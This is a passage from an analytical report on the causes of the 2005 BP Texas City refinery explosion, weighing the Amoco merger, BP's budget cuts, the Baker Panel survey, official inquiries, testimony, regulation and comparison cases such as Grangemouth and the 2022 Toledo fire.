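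The consultants' explanation was that managers were judged on injuries and budgets while they were in the job, whereas the results of saving money on equipment might arrive later, "on someone else's watch." If that is right, frequent changes of manager make the problem worse, because each manager has less reason to expect to be there when the equipment fails.

The Baker Panel counted nine plant managers at the Texas City refinery since 1997, five of them between 2001 and 2003. When the refinery's leaders asked what made safety especially difficult there, the Telos consultants replied that they had never seen so many leadership changes in so short a time. They mentioned the Amoco merger, the turnover under BP that followed it, and the difficulty of governing the combined South Houston site. BP formed that site in 2001 and dissolved it in 2004. While it existed, the process safety group reported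 to a department that served all the plants, not to the refinery's leader.

The merger seems to have caused little of this turnover directly. Amoco's refinery manager stayed on at first, and the fastest changes came two to five years later, during BP's own reorganization. Toledo, which BP had owned long before it bought Amoco, had four plant managers in six years. BP may have normally moved managers quickly, in which case the merger mattered because it put Texas City under a company that did so. The available count covers only two years under Amoco, too few to tell whether Amoco changed managers less often.

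The Telos findings are limited because more than 60 percent of the interviewees were supervisors and the comparison with other organizations rested on the consultants' own experience. Senior people from contracting firms offered a more useful comparison. They knew neighboring plants and pointed out many hazards that they said would not be found there. Their evidence is anecdotal, but they had less reason than BP's employees to hold a grudge against the refinery's managers.

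### The Baker Panel's survey of five refineries

The Baker Panel gave its own survey in May 2006, 14 months after the explosion. It found no suitable existing questionnaire, so it wrote one with 65 statements about subjects such as reporting, training, equipment and supervisors' support. Respondents could agree, tend to agree, tend to disagree, disagree, or choose a question mark if they didn't know or had no opinion. Overall, 72 percent of employees and contractors took part, with rates ranging from 65 percent at Whiting to 76 percent at Texas City. The Panel generally treated it as a good sign when more than 80 percent of respondents answered positively, and thought managers should pay particular attention when more than 25 percent answered negatively.

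It used three statements to illustrate the differences between refineries. The table gives the percentage of positive answers from BP employees in nine job groups likely to deal with process hazards. The statement about reporting was worded negatively in the questionnaire, so disagreeing with it counted as a positive answer.

| Refinery | Owner before BP | The culture encourages raising process safety concerns | Workers don't bother to report minor incidents (percent disagreeing) | Short-term financial goals do not compromise process safety |
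|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry Point | ARCO | 95 | 77 | 83 |
| Carson | ARCO | 86 | 54 | 80 |
| Whiting | Amoco | 87 | 62 | 69 |
| Texas City | Amoco | 72 | 47 | 56 |
| Toledo | None (long-standing BP refinery) | 67 | 56 | 54 |

Texas City scored below the five-refinery average on 62 of the 65 statements and Toledo on 56. Amoco never owned Toledo, so the fact that it scored about as badly weakens the case for blaming Amoco for the culture at Texas City.

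### Do the scores follow former ownership?

The scores divide only partly by former owner. On the question about financial goals, both former ARCO refineries scored well above both former Amoco ones. On the other two questions, Whiting scored higher than Carson, by one point and eight points. The gaps between refineries with the same former owner were also large. Whiting scored 13 to 15 points above Texas City on each question, and Cherry Point scored 23 points above Carson on reporting. The average gap between the ARCO pair and the Amoco pair was 11 points on the first two questions and 19 on the third.

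Even the clear result on financial goals could be due to chance. There are ten ways to choose two refineries out of five, so the two from ARCO would take the top two places one time in ten if ownership made no difference. The Panel also chose these three statements because they produced large gaps.

The low scores on financial goals may reflect BP's cuts more than anything Amoco did, and the answers fit either explanation equally well. The three refineries BP already owned when it set its 25 percent cost target in 1999 scored 54 to 69 percent, while the two it bought from ARCO the next year scored 80 and 83. Five refineries are too few to separate the two explanations, and the ARCO plants differed in other ways.

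Workers and managers at Cherry Point described the refinery as a family. Many of them live near one another in a remote part of Washington State, and some had helped build the refinery. A safety committee of 60 volunteers had a budget of $750,000. Cherry Point was the only one of the five refineries without a union, though the Baker Panel thought the quality of relations between managers and workers mattered more than whether the workers had a union. Cherry Point's smaller size probably helped its safety culture, but Toledo was about half as big and had one of the worst cultures. Staff at Cherry Point were often suspicious of BP's programs and gave them no credit for the refinery's safety culture.

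The Carson refinery shows that an owner can change a plant's culture. Its staff remembered the 1990s under ARCO as a bad period for safety. After three significant process safety incidents in 1998, the plant manager got money from ARCO for repairs and made it clear that anyone could report a concern without fear of reprisal. Many interviewees credited those actions with the improvement in culture, which came before BP bought ARCO.

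At Whiting, the other former Amoco refinery, many staff said that Amoco had cared more about production than safety. They felt freer to report concerns under BP, although some thought BP had cut the refinery's funding after the merger. This is evidence that some of the refineries' problems predated BP. At Texas City, people traced the bad relations between managers and the union to well before the merger. Many blamed Amoco's 1985 decision to abolish the chief operator post, held by an experienced hourly worker who supervised the others on a unit. Almost all the hourly workers there said that first Amoco and then BP had been unwilling to spend enough on maintenance.

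### Managers, operators and contractors

Within Texas City, operators gave much more negative answers about process safety than operations managers did. Thirty-three percent of operators said process safety came second to production in their work group, compared with 7 percent of operations managers. Forty-seven percent of operators said workers didn't bother to report minor incidents, compared with 29 percent of operations managers. The gap was wider at Toledo, where 54 percent of operators but only 12 percent of operations managers disagreed that management put a high priority on process safety through its actions.

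Contractors at Texas City gave even worse answers than operators on some statements. Forty-six percent said process safety came second to production, and 61 percent said workers didn't bother to report minor incidents. These figures are probably too high, because the wording seems to have confused some people. Forty-two percent of Texas City's contractors agreed that process equipment was *not* regularly tested, but only 6 percent disagreed with the statement that alarms and other safety devices *were* regularly tested. At Cherry Point the corresponding figures were 43 and 4 percent.

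Some gap is reasonable because equipment and alarms differ. But the gap was more than 35 points among contractors at all five refineries, while among operators it was never more than 14. Most likely, many contractors missed the "not" or tended to agree with whatever they read. Many hourly workers at Texas City said that some contractors there were not fluent in English, which could have added to the confusion. Answers to positively worded statements, and answers from operators, are more reliable.

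### How far the survey can be trusted

The survey recorded opinions, and some respondents may have known little about the subject of a statement. Rodríguez and colleagues prefer the term safety *climate* for what it measured, meaning employees' perceptions of how much priority safety gets. They keep *culture* for the shared values and experience behind those perceptions. In their terms, the scores can show that Texas City's staff had less confidence in process safety than Cherry Point's, but not why.

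The timing is a bigger problem. By May 2006 Texas City had been through the explosion and a six-month shutdown, which began as Hurricane Rita approached in September 2005. BP had promised to spend $1 billion there over five years and was restarting units only after inspecting every piece of equipment in them. Managers said that the culture had improved noticeably since the restart began in March. If so, a survey in early 2005 might have produced even lower scores. But the deaths of 15 people could also have made the staff more critical of conditions they had previously accepted. Nobody had given the questionnaire at BP before, so neither effect can be measured. The Telos findings suggest that the complaints predated the explosion, since staff had already told the consultants about pressure for production, poor training and neglected equipment.

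There was no outside benchmark for Texas City. The Baker Panel published its questionnaire so that other companies could use it, and their results might have shown whether Texas City was unusual for the industry or only for BP. Two years later, Rodríguez and colleagues sent a survey about the questionnaire to 5,106 people and got 384 replies. Those who replied reported that few organizations had used it.

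## The official inquiries and sworn testimony: what they concluded and where they disagree

The inquiries agree on the basic sequence: operators overfilled the tower, an old vent stack released the liquid, and occupied trailers stood too close. They disagree about why it happened. The CSB blamed cost cutting, while the Baker Panel wrote that it lacked enough information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety. The CSB and BP's own investigators disagree more sharply, over whether the decisions of senior executives were among the causes.

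### BP's investigation of the accident

BP first publicly explained the explosion on 17 May 2005, eight weeks after it happened. *BP blames personnel mistakes for refinery explosion* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005) reports that a team of BP executives and specialists concluded that personnel failures before and during the startup had led to the explosion.

The same inquiry, led by the BP executive John Mogford, published its final report in December. It identified four "critical factors," without which the explosion would not have happened or would have done much less harm:

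- the loss of containment
- the startup procedures, and how staff applied their knowledge and skills
- the control of work and the placing of the trailers
- the design of the vent stack

*BP* (2005), an article in the trade magazine EHS Today, summarizes the underlying causes that Mogford's team identified: morale and trust had eroded, managers had not made process safety a consistent priority, people did not recognize hazards, and nobody had an early warning that standards were slipping. The team also found that many changes in an already complex organization had left workers confused about who was responsible for what. Those changes could be the merger, the creation and breakup of the South Houston site, or the rapid changes of manager, so the finding is weak evidence about any one of them.

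None of these causes is a shortage of money, and BP's spokesman later cited the inquiry to defend the company's budgets. But the four critical factors were all events or conditions at the unit itself. A budget decision made in London years earlier could hardly have been listed among them, so its absence does not mean the inquiry found that it made no difference.

BP accepted the findings. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the CSB, called the report "a sober look in the mirror" and praised the company for publishing it.

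A second team working for BP, led by James Stanley, a former senior official at the workplace safety regulator OSHA, had already placed more of the responsibility on managers. It finished its audit of the refinery in June 2005. According to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, Stanley's team thought the refinery's procedures were generally well designed and its workforce could perform well, but its senior leaders would have to change their behavior significantly.

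### The review of managers' accountability

BP then asked Wilhelm Bonse-Geuking, a senior executive in its European business, to lead a review of how far individual managers were to blame. His team of executives and lawyers reported in February 2007. BP wanted to keep the report confidential, but a Texas judge ordered its release that spring.

EHS Today's *BP Report* (2007) describes four tiers of accountability. The team put four people in the top tier and recommended that BP end their employment on fair terms. They were Mike Hoffman and Pat Gower, who held senior refining posts, Don Parus, who ran the Texas City refinery, and Willie Willis, who managed the part of it that included the ISOM unit. When The Washington Times (2007) reported on the document in May, Hoffman had resigned and the other three still worked for BP.

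Parus is awkward to blame because, as director, he ordered the 2002 study of the refinery's condition, commissioned the Telos survey and won back part of the 2005 budget cut. He had also come up through Amoco, according to Facing South's *Blast at BP Texas refinery in '05 foreshadowed Gulf disaster* (2010), so BP had put a manager with an Amoco background in charge of a former Amoco refinery. Hoffman appears to have improved the safety culture at the Carson refinery when ARCO owned it. If so, he did well at one refinery, with money from its owner, and later failed in a bigger job at BP, which is some reason to look beyond the individuals.

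The team placed John Manzoni, the head of refining and marketing, in the second tier. It found that he had put commercial matters ahead of process safety and should have done more about the risks long before the explosion, but concluded that his shortcomings "did not contribute to the fundamental root causes." The team also agreed with BP's decision to fire six refinery workers, and wrote that serious mistakes by the ISOM staff were "at the root of the explosion."

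BP's investigators and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board contradict each other here. The CSB listed failures by senior executives and the board of directors as root causes, and argued that focusing on mistakes by operators and supervisors missed the underlying causes. The CSB has the better evidence on the operators. Most earlier startups of the unit had also produced high liquid levels in the tower, and BP's own team, under Mogford, wrote that departing from procedure had become "custom and practice." If several crews had been making the same mistake for years, firing the most recent crew would not have prevented another accident.

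The final wording of the accountability review is also a poor guide to how strongly the review team felt. Bonse-Geuking testified that early drafts had found "negligence" and said that executives "ignored" process safety. In the final version these became "inattention" and "failed to appreciate." He said the team wanted to remove emotional elements, but also that he had signed the final version without noticing all the changes or finding out who made them. Oil Change International's *BP Explosion Report ‘Toned Down’* (2007), a campaign group's summary of a Financial Times story, adds the newspaper's view that the changes appeared to limit BP's legal liability. "Negligence" has a legal meaning that "inattention" lacks.

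### Did cost cutting cause the explosion?

The CSB divided its findings into root causes and contributing causes. The root causes included a lack of effective oversight by BP's board, executives' attention to personal safety over process safety, too little money to prevent major accidents, and an ISOM unit without a flare or automatic controls. The contributing causes, such as broken instruments and badly placed trailers, were mostly closer to the accident. The CSB classed the trailers, one of BP's four critical factors, as only a contributing cause.

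This partly reflects a difference in method. The CSB considers something a root cause if correcting it would prevent many similar accidents, even if another cause contributed more to this explosion.

The CSB found that budget cuts had impaired process safety at Texas City. In its summary, it blamed "cost-cutting and failure to invest in the 1990s by Amoco and then BP," but it named only BP in its list of root causes. Amoco no longer existed and could not act on a recommendation, so the list should not be read as dividing responsibility between the two owners.

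The Baker Panel, as its charter required, did not look for root causes or assign blame. It also had no access to the refineries' budget requests and the amounts BP granted, so it could not check whether BP had refused any requests for safety money. BP's refining vice president told the Panel that he had never seen BP fail to fund the fix for a known safety problem, but he acknowledged that some of the refineries had been short of investment.

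The Baker Panel considered two explanations for how both could be true. Refinery managers may not have seen a need to spend more, or they may have asked for less because they thought their bosses wanted low figures or would reward them for cutting costs. The panel couldn't determine which was right, partly because BP's budgets had no separate category for safety and partly because most of the managers from 2000 to 2004 had moved on.

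The Panel had the impression that BP had not acted urgently enough to make up for many years of insufficient funding, so it and the CSB agree that Texas City was underfunded. The Panel did not determine whether anyone had deliberately withheld money from safety. The CSB's conclusion does not depend on this, since a budget cut can damage a refinery even if the person ordering it expects no harm.

John Browne, BP's chief executive, told staff in October 2006 that refining had developed a "make do" mentality when money was short, and that a business which goes without something for long enough stops noticing it is missing. The Panel generally agreed. If that is what happened, there may have been few refused requests for investigators to find.

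The evidence still conflicts on some facts. BP staff told the Panel that requests for money to comply with the law and keep a refinery running were usually met in full. The CSB's documents show that the planned 25 percent cut for 2005 initially covered this kind of spending at Texas City, and that refining managers at first refused to restore it. The CSB also found that budget pressure had affected the decision not to replace the ISOM vent stack on several occasions. This is close to the evidence the Panel lacked, although it doesn't show that the people who chose the cheaper option understood how dangerous it was.

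The Panel also doubted that the absolute level of spending determined how safe a refinery was. It observed that the industry's most reliable refineries often don't spend the most on maintenance. That is a good reason not to judge safety by the size of a budget, but it doesn't justify cutting the budget of a refinery already in poor repair.

BP continued to dispute the link between its budgets and the accident, according to Convenience Store News' *Former BP Chief Deposed on Deadly Refinery Explosion*. Some executives were more critical in private. Tony Hayward, who ran exploration and production, warned staff in an internal memo that trying to get "more for less" caused trouble unless managers did it with great judgment, as Convenience Store News' *Company Execs Turn on BP* reported. BP planned to raise spending on maintenance, inspection and training at its American refineries from $1.2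 billion in 2005 to an average of $1.7 billion a year from 2007 to 2010. The increase suggests BP thought the earlier level was too low, though companies often spend more after a disaster whatever they think of their old budgets.

### What the inquiries found about the merger

The CSB was the most direct about the merger. It concluded that poorly managed mergers, reorganizations and budget cuts had greatly increased the risk of a catastrophe, and that BP lost its focus on process safety when it replaced Amoco's central system with a decentralized one.

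The CSB's evidence for the second claim is weaker than its evidence on costs. It relied partly on an article by Jack Philley, a process safety specialist, who had warned in 2002 that downsizing and reorganization could push a company toward doing only the legal minimum. The CSB applied these "general observations" to Texas City and concluded that the changes had weakened the refinery's process safety program, its employees' motivation and its managers' accountability. That conclusion is a reasonable inference rather than a measurement. The Telos consultants' remarks about constant changes of leadership are better evidence because they were about Texas City itself.

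The CSB's formal root cause is the narrower finding that executives did not make sure anyone evaluated how major organizational changes affected safety. The CSB supports this well, since the refinery's managers discussed such changes but generally did not put them through a management of change review. However, the lack of a review does not show that a change did any harm.

The CSB also drew on the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who later wrote a book about the explosion, *Failure to Learn* (2008). It cited his earlier arguments that an organization's culture comes from what its top managers pay attention to, measure and fund, and that a company preoccupied with injury statistics can fail to notice its process safety getting worse. Both arguments fit BP's bonuses and its response to audits.

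The first argument doesn't explain, though, why Cherry Point and Toledo had very different safety cultures despite having the same top managers after 2000. The Baker Panel struggled to find any culture that BP's five refineries shared. Either BP's executives had less influence on culture than Hopkins's argument implies, or five years was too short for them to replace the culture each refinery already had. The second possibility would leave more of the blame for Texas City's culture with Amoco.

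The Baker Panel provides the most concrete evidence that BP lost refining expertise through the merger. BP eliminated several thousand American jobs in connection with the merger, many of them in refining. It then outsourced much of its refining technology work, losing several hundred engineers, and lost more experienced people through later reorganizations and retirement. The technology group shrank to as few as 35 people before BP rebuilt it to more than 150 by the time of the Panel's report. BP apparently took years to notice the loss because nothing went visibly wrong soon after each round of cuts.

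The people who remained had little influence. The Panel found process safety specialists in seven parts of the company, but three executives who were also responsible for budgets and production made some of the most important decisions about the American refineries. This supports the idea that the merger weakened ownership of process safety. It doesn't link the engineers' departure to what happened at the tower, because the Panel did not ask whether any of them would have prevented a particular failure in the ISOM unit. The Panel also thought that some of the refineries' process safety problems came from systems older than BP's ownership.

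Several of the Panel's ten recommendations would have restored some of the central control that BP had given up. The Panel asked for a single process safety management system for the refineries, better coordinated support for their managers, and clear responsibility for process safety at every level. It also recommended training, better audits, and indicators that would warn of trouble before an accident. It asked BP's board to hire an independent monitor for at least five years, receive an annual report from the monitor, and publish its own account of progress. The CSB separately asked BP to appoint an outside director with experience of refineries and process safety.

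### What the testimony is worth

Victims and their families brought hundreds of lawsuits, and their lawyers questioned BP's managers under oath in depositions, which are recorded pretrial interviews. A witness who lies in a deposition risks prosecution, and a hostile lawyer can press for details that an official investigator might let pass. But witnesses prepare with their own lawyers, and "I don't recall" is very hard to disprove. BP settled hundreds of the cases before a jury could decide whom to believe, and set aside $1.6 billion for legal claims, according to Fox News' *Report Cites Unsafe Conditions at BP Refineries Before Deadly Texas City Explosion*.

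Browne's deposition was the most anticipated and one of the least informative. BP argued that he had no personal knowledge of the relevant decisions. The Texas Supreme Court limited the questioning, and he testified by telephone for about an hour on 4 April 2008, after he had left the company. The account in Southeast Texas Record's *BP's Browne gives deposition regarding explosion* comes mostly from Brent Coon, the lawyer who questioned him. Coon said Browne denied knowing that budget cuts were causing problems with the refinery's equipment, but knew that cost pressure had led the industry to postpone routine maintenance. Coon also said Browne acknowledged approving cuts in refining.

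Coon, who represented many of the victims, held a press conference after Browne's deposition but conceded that the testimony had produced no "smoking gun." *All show, no go*, an editorial in the Southeast Texas Record, mocked the event as an anticlimax. A column on the legal news site LawFuel, written after the 76-page transcript came out, reported that Browne most often answered that he was not aware or did not recall. He had not read the CSB's report but said someone had described it to him in a meeting.

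Browne's admission that he approved cuts is credible because it counts against him, but documents had already established it. His denial protected him, so it deserves less weight, though it could still be true. The Baker Panel found that BP combined its safety data as it passed up the company, so formal reports to the refining and marketing division no longer showed each refinery separately. Manzoni has less of an excuse, because Texas City's managers had briefed him in person in July 2004. Parus had also told his bosses in London that most of the refinery's workers thought it unsafe, according to a CBS broadcast described in ISHN's *BP's own experts knew of risks at Texas plant* (2006).

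Testimony from lower-ranking staff was more useful. Walt Wundrow, the refinery's technical manager, was questioned in 2006 about an outside audit that BP had agreed to in its settlement with OSHA. The Independent's *Texas blast lessons were not learnt, BP executive claims* (2006) reported that he did not believe the auditors had found any unit without a deficiency. BP replied that some of the findings might not be serious. Wundrow was describing the auditors' written findings, which a lawyer could check, and his answer went against his employer's interest. It suggests that the ISOM unit was not exceptional, though it is evidence about 2006 and not about the years before the explosion.

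Some of the frankest remarks were unsworn. Greg Coleman, a former BP vice president for health, safety and the environment, told the company's internal investigators that Browne had "no passion, no curiosity, no interest" in safety. BP confirmed that the interview notes were genuine, according to Oil Change International's *BP Boss “Showed No Interest In Safety”* (2006). The notes were never meant for publication, so Coleman had little reason to say things for public effect. But he was giving his opinion of a former boss and did not connect Browne's attitude to any decision about Texas City.

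Interviews with reporters in 2010, after BP's Deepwater Horizon disaster, are weaker evidence still. Pat Nickerson, a former construction adviser at the refinery, told Facing South that his bosses had told him to keep quiet about the safety problems he raised. Senko, a contractor, told PBS (2010) that his safety manager had threatened to quit over conditions there in March 2005, and that he had persuaded the manager to stay for the last two weeks of the job. The main reason to believe both accounts is that they fit what staff told Telos before the explosion.

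### The regulator

OSHA had a chance to get rid of this kind of vent stack before the merger. In 1992 it cited a similar drum and stack at Texas City as unsafe. Amoco argued that the design met industry standards, and OSHA withdrew the citation in a 1994 settlement. In 1993 Amoco had considered replacing all its stacks of this type but dropped the plan, which would have cost $400 million. If OSHA had upheld the citation, Amoco might have had to deal with the ISOM stack too, and the merger would have mattered much less.

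OSHA's most thorough process safety check is the Program Quality Verification inspection. The CSB found that between 1995 and March 2005 federal inspectors carried out 21 of these at refineries in response to accidents, complaints or other events, but none that OSHA had planned. The Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that, according to the CSB's Don Holmstrom, OSHA made one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998. The two statements are probably consistent, because the CSB's figures also include one planned refinery inspection under a separate local program, which may well be the one Holmstrom meant. Either way, the CSB mentions no planned inspection of Texas City under BP.

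OSHA had few people who could do this work. One of its officials told the CSB that the only fully trained and experienced team in the country was in Houston and had three or four inspectors. Britain had 105 inspectors for hazardous sites, and they spent between 80 and 150 days a year on each of its nine refineries. OSHA also chose workplaces for planned inspections largely by their injury rates, so it relied on the same misleading measure as BP's executives.

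Weak federal inspection may also explain some of the difference between BP's refineries. Carson is in southern California, where state and local inspectors visited almost daily, and many of its employees told the Baker Panel that the visits made the refinery safer. Carson's better safety culture may therefore be partly due to its location, not just to ARCO.

In September 2005 BP agreed to pay OSHA a $21 million fine, then the largest in the agency's history, for more than 300 violations. The fine was less than the $33 million that Texas City had cut from its safety and compliance capital in 1999. In late 2007 BP agreed to plead guilty to a federal environmental crime over the explosion and pay $50 million. Together, the two penalties came to less than 5 percent of what BP set aside for legal claims, so for a company weighing the cost of an accident, lawsuits were a larger financial risk than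 government penalties.

OSHA returned to the refinery in 2009. After a six-month inspection, it fined BP a record $87 million for failing to correct hazards after the explosion, as the chair of a U.S. Senate hearing recalled the following year. BP declined to send anyone to the hearing. BP sold the refinery in 2013.

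## Comparison cases and statistical studies: does a merger or a budget cut cause accidents?

Nobody can observe what would have happened at Texas City if Amoco had stayed independent, so the remaining evidence comes from BP sites that Amoco never owned and from large samples of workplaces that changed owners. BP had similar problems at a refinery it ran long before the merger, and a change of owner does not usually make injuries more common. Neither result settles whether the merger made an explosion more likely.

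### Grangemouth

BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland dates from 1924 and never belonged to Amoco. It combined a refinery, chemical plants and a terminal for North Sea oil and gas. The complex had three serious accidents in two weeks in 2000. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), led the investigation.

According to the HSE's *Major Incident Investigation Report* (2003), the first was a power failure on 29 May. Someone digging a trench had damaged an underground cable, and a circuit breaker that should have isolated the fault failed. The drainage pumps lost power, and water flooded tunnels that carried steam pipes under a public road. Staff closed a drain on one pipe to inspect it safely, and nobody reopened the drain. Water collected inside the pipe, which burst on 7 June. The power failure had also shut down the catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks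 heavy oil into lighter products. As operators restarted it on 10 June, a badly fitted pipe joint from the 1950s failed, and the escaping hydrocarbons caught fire. No one was seriously injured, which the HSE put down largely to luck. BP pleaded guilty to two charges and paid £1 million in fines.

The power failure led to the other two accidents, so the three are closer to one event than to three independent ones. But the complex had already had four other incidents since July 1999 with effects beyond its fence.

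Much of what the HSE found resembled conditions at Texas City. Low injury rates had made managers too optimistic about safety, the site had no key indicators for leaks, and management of change had fallen short in all three accidents. The site's managers put a relatively high emphasis on the short-term benefits of cost and speed. The 2004 article by Texas City's process safety manager and two colleagues, which the CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) quotes, was blunter. It described safety as "unofficially sacrificed to cost reductions" and said that staff under cost pressure had eventually stopped asking the right questions.

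However, the HSE looked into public claims that low investment and job cuts had contributed to the accidents and found no evidence for either. BP showed that its investment was above the industry benchmark. The CSB left this out of its account of Grangemouth. The CSB also wrote that the HSE had found that pressure on costs led to "unsafe compromises," which is stronger than the HSE's own wording.

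The benchmark isn't conclusive, though. As at Texas City, some of the spending probably went on equipment that kept failing, since the HSE noted that the unreliable plant made heavy demands on maintenance staff. The refinery's managers put more effort into capital projects and fixing problems than into the long-term upkeep of existing equipment.

### BP's management model or the merger?

Grangemouth shows that BP could run a refinery badly without Amoco's involvement. It is weaker evidence against BP's system of independent business units, because the decentralization that the HSE criticized was mostly inside the site, where the oil, chemicals and exploration businesses had long run their own operations in a "loose federation." The HSE thought BP's central policies were good, and that none of the three accidents would have happened if the site had followed them consistently.

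But the HSE also faulted BP's corporate management for failing to notice the decline and step in sooner. That criticism does apply to the way BP ran its business units.

The timing also complicates the comparison. In April 2000, a month before the accidents, BP put the whole complex under a single leadership team. The HSE blamed the old structure, which the new team had not had time to fix, but BP's audit also found that managers had too many initiatives to set priorities properly. The reorganization may have been the right remedy but may also have distracted people while it was under way.

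The merger also affected Grangemouth in 2000, because BP's 1999 cost target applied to every business unit. The site's earlier history better shows how BP operated without Amoco. A hydrocracker, another unit that breaks down heavy oil, exploded there on 22 March 1987. The HSE's *The Hydrocracker Explosion and Fire at BP Oil, Grangemouth Refinery* (2021) lists level measurement among the technical issues, along with a pressure relief system that designers had sized for a fire but not for a sudden rush of gas from the vessel upstream. In 1988 a court fined BP £750,000 over that explosion and another fatal accident at the refinery. The fine came ten years before the merger and seven before John Browne became chief executive, so neither his management system nor Amoco can explain the explosion.

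Other companies had serious accidents too. Three of Britain's nine refineries had accidents within one year serious enough for the authorities to notify the European Commission. The HSE had also found that comparable businesses concentrated on injuries at the expense of major hazards.

The uneven distribution of process safety losses among BP's refineries is another reason not to attribute everything to BP's management. The CSB told a public meeting in 2007 that BP had 18 refineries worldwide in 2004. An even split would have given each a little under 6 percent of the losses, but Texas City had 45 percent over five years. Its size accounts for some of that. Since all 18 refineries had the same owner, though, something particular to Texas City must also have contributed, and the condition in which Amoco left it is an obvious candidate.

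BP and Amoco did think differently about costs. In a 1999 email quoted by PBS, Robert Mancini of BP's risk management team wrote that BP accepted putting a price on a human life in cost-benefit analysis, while Amoco was generally unwilling to. A BP report the next year used $10 million per life. Government agencies also price lives when they assess regulations. At BP's figure, the 15 deaths at Texas City would have counted for $150 million, a tenth of the financial losses from the explosion. Those losses gave BP ample reason to prevent the accident, so its failure to see how likely one was probably mattered more than the price it put on a life.

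### What Grangemouth did next

After the accidents, Grangemouth adopted some of Amoco's safety practices. Macnaughton and Watson (2004), two BP process safety specialists, explain in *Lessons from Grangemouth* that Amoco's refining organization had found gaps in the US federal process safety rules and written a fuller set of requirements. BP's refineries worldwide adopted these requirements. Grangemouth also used an Amoco template to set up a process safety committee in September 2000. The merger therefore spread Amoco's methods to refineries that had never used them, even though BP had broken up Amoco's process safety group in Chicago.

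The site then cut almost 1,000 jobs. About 1,400 people worked there in 2004, so the cuts may have removed around two-fifths of the workforce. Macnaughton and Watson report that over the same period, occupational safety improved fourfold and leaks from corroded or cracked equipment fell. They were writing about their own employer, and the fourfold figure measures personal safety, a measure that had misled managers there before. Still, the fall in leaks makes this a counterexample to the idea that deep job cuts always make a plant more dangerous.

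BP handled these cuts differently from the ones at Texas City in 1999. It told the HSE that it had assessed whether the new organization would harm safety, and that it was spending up to twice as much as comparable sites on maintaining its existing plant. At Texas City, BP had cut staff and safety-related capital spending together, generally without such a review.

### The refinery that refused the full cut

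The most direct test of the 1999 target's effect would compare refineries that met it with refineries that did not. At least one missed it because its business unit leader refused to make the full cut. But the CSB does not identify the refinery or its country, and it gives no figures for what the refinery spent or how often it leaked afterward.

A clean record at a refinery that didn't make the full budget cut would prove little. By the end of 2004, none of BP's 18 refineries had suffered an explosion like the one at Texas City in 2005, whether or not they had made the cut in full. A leader willing to defy BP's London headquarters over safety probably also ran a more careful refinery in other ways, so it would be hard to credit the budget alone. A fair comparison would set each refinery's leaks and overdue inspections from 1998 onward against the size of its cut.

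The refusal does show that the target left some room for judgment, so Texas City's managers share responsibility for coming so close to it.

### BP's later accidents

Texas City remained dangerous after March 2005. Equipment failures caused accidents in two other process units within months, and a motorized lift accident killed a worker in July 2006. Another worker died in January 2008, and BP then admitted that it had fallen short of safety standards, according to ISHN's *BP admits safety failings after latest Texas City fatality* (2008). Problems that had built up over more than a decade evidently took years to fix, even with the $1 billion BP had promised to spend.

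The fire that killed two workers at the Toledo refinery on 20 September 2022 is a much better comparison for Texas City than BP's largest later disaster, the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, which happened on an offshore drilling rig. Toledo had never belonged to Amoco, and it had scored about as badly as Texas City in the Baker Panel's survey.

As at Texas City, a vessel overfilled. At about 6:09 p.m., naphtha, a light and very flammable liquid, began to fill a drum that normally held only vapor. The CSB's *Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Refinery* (2023) describes it overflowing into the vapor piping and reaching boilers and furnaces around the refinery, several of which began to smoke. At about 6:32, naphtha also began draining from the drum onto the ground, and at 6:46 the vapor cloud ignited. The two employees who died were brothers. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the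 accident released more than 23,000 pounds of naphtha and cost about $597 million in damage and lost use of the refinery.

The refinery's hazard reviews had identified the risk of an overflow, but the safeguards did not prevent one, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*. BP had investigated a related incident in the same part of the refinery in 2019 but had not developed new safeguards, Chemistry World reported. In the 12 hours before the fire, operators had to deal with more than 3,700 alarms, or about five a minute.

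Excessive alarms were an old problem at BP. After the 2000 accidents, the HSE found that Grangemouth did not handle alarms adequately. In 1997 and 1998, BP had reviewed the recommendations about alarms that the HSE made after an accident at a Texaco refinery, but it had not finished acting on them.

The Toledo accident shows that a BP refinery that had never belonged to Amoco could overfill a vessel after earlier warnings. It provides little evidence about cost cutting. The CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) lists four safety issues, none of them about money: preventing overflows, managing abnormal situations, alarm floods and learning from incidents. US investigators concluded in March 2023 that BP had broken process safety rules and had not trained workers properly, according to Powder & Bulk Solids' *BP Toledo Refinery Had Problems, Leak Before Fire*.

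Showing that BP was worse than its competitors would require a count of accidents per refinery per year across the industry. A list of BP's accidents is not enough, because its competitors have had accidents too.

### What happens to injuries when companies change owners

Larger studies avoid the problem of choosing cases because something went wrong. The largest, *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020), followed American workplaces after private equity firms bought their parent companies. These firms typically borrow heavily to buy a company and hope to sell it later at a profit, so one might expect them to cut safety spending.

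The researchers linked 13,452 workplaces to 244 listed companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007. They compared these with workplaces of similar size in the same industry, using government injury data. Their method, known as difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at the comparison workplaces from the change at the ones that private equity firms bought:

effect = (after − before, bought workplaces) − (after − before, comparison workplaces)

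Subtracting the change at the comparison workplaces removes any industry-wide decline in injuries. Annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees more than at those workplaces between the four years before a buyout and the four years after it. That is 11.1 to 15.0 percent of the earlier rate, which implies a drop from about 6.7 injuries per 100 employees to between 5.7 and 5.9. The improvement appeared in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth.

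The companies do not seem to have achieved this by hiding injuries, because OSHA's surprise inspections also found violations less often after buyouts. Nor did they simply cut dangerous jobs, since most of the job losses were at workplaces with relatively few injuries. Executives told the researchers that the new owners monitored operations more closely and refocused companies on their main business. Cohn and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Bernstein and Sheen, who found that restaurants' health ratings improved after buyouts.

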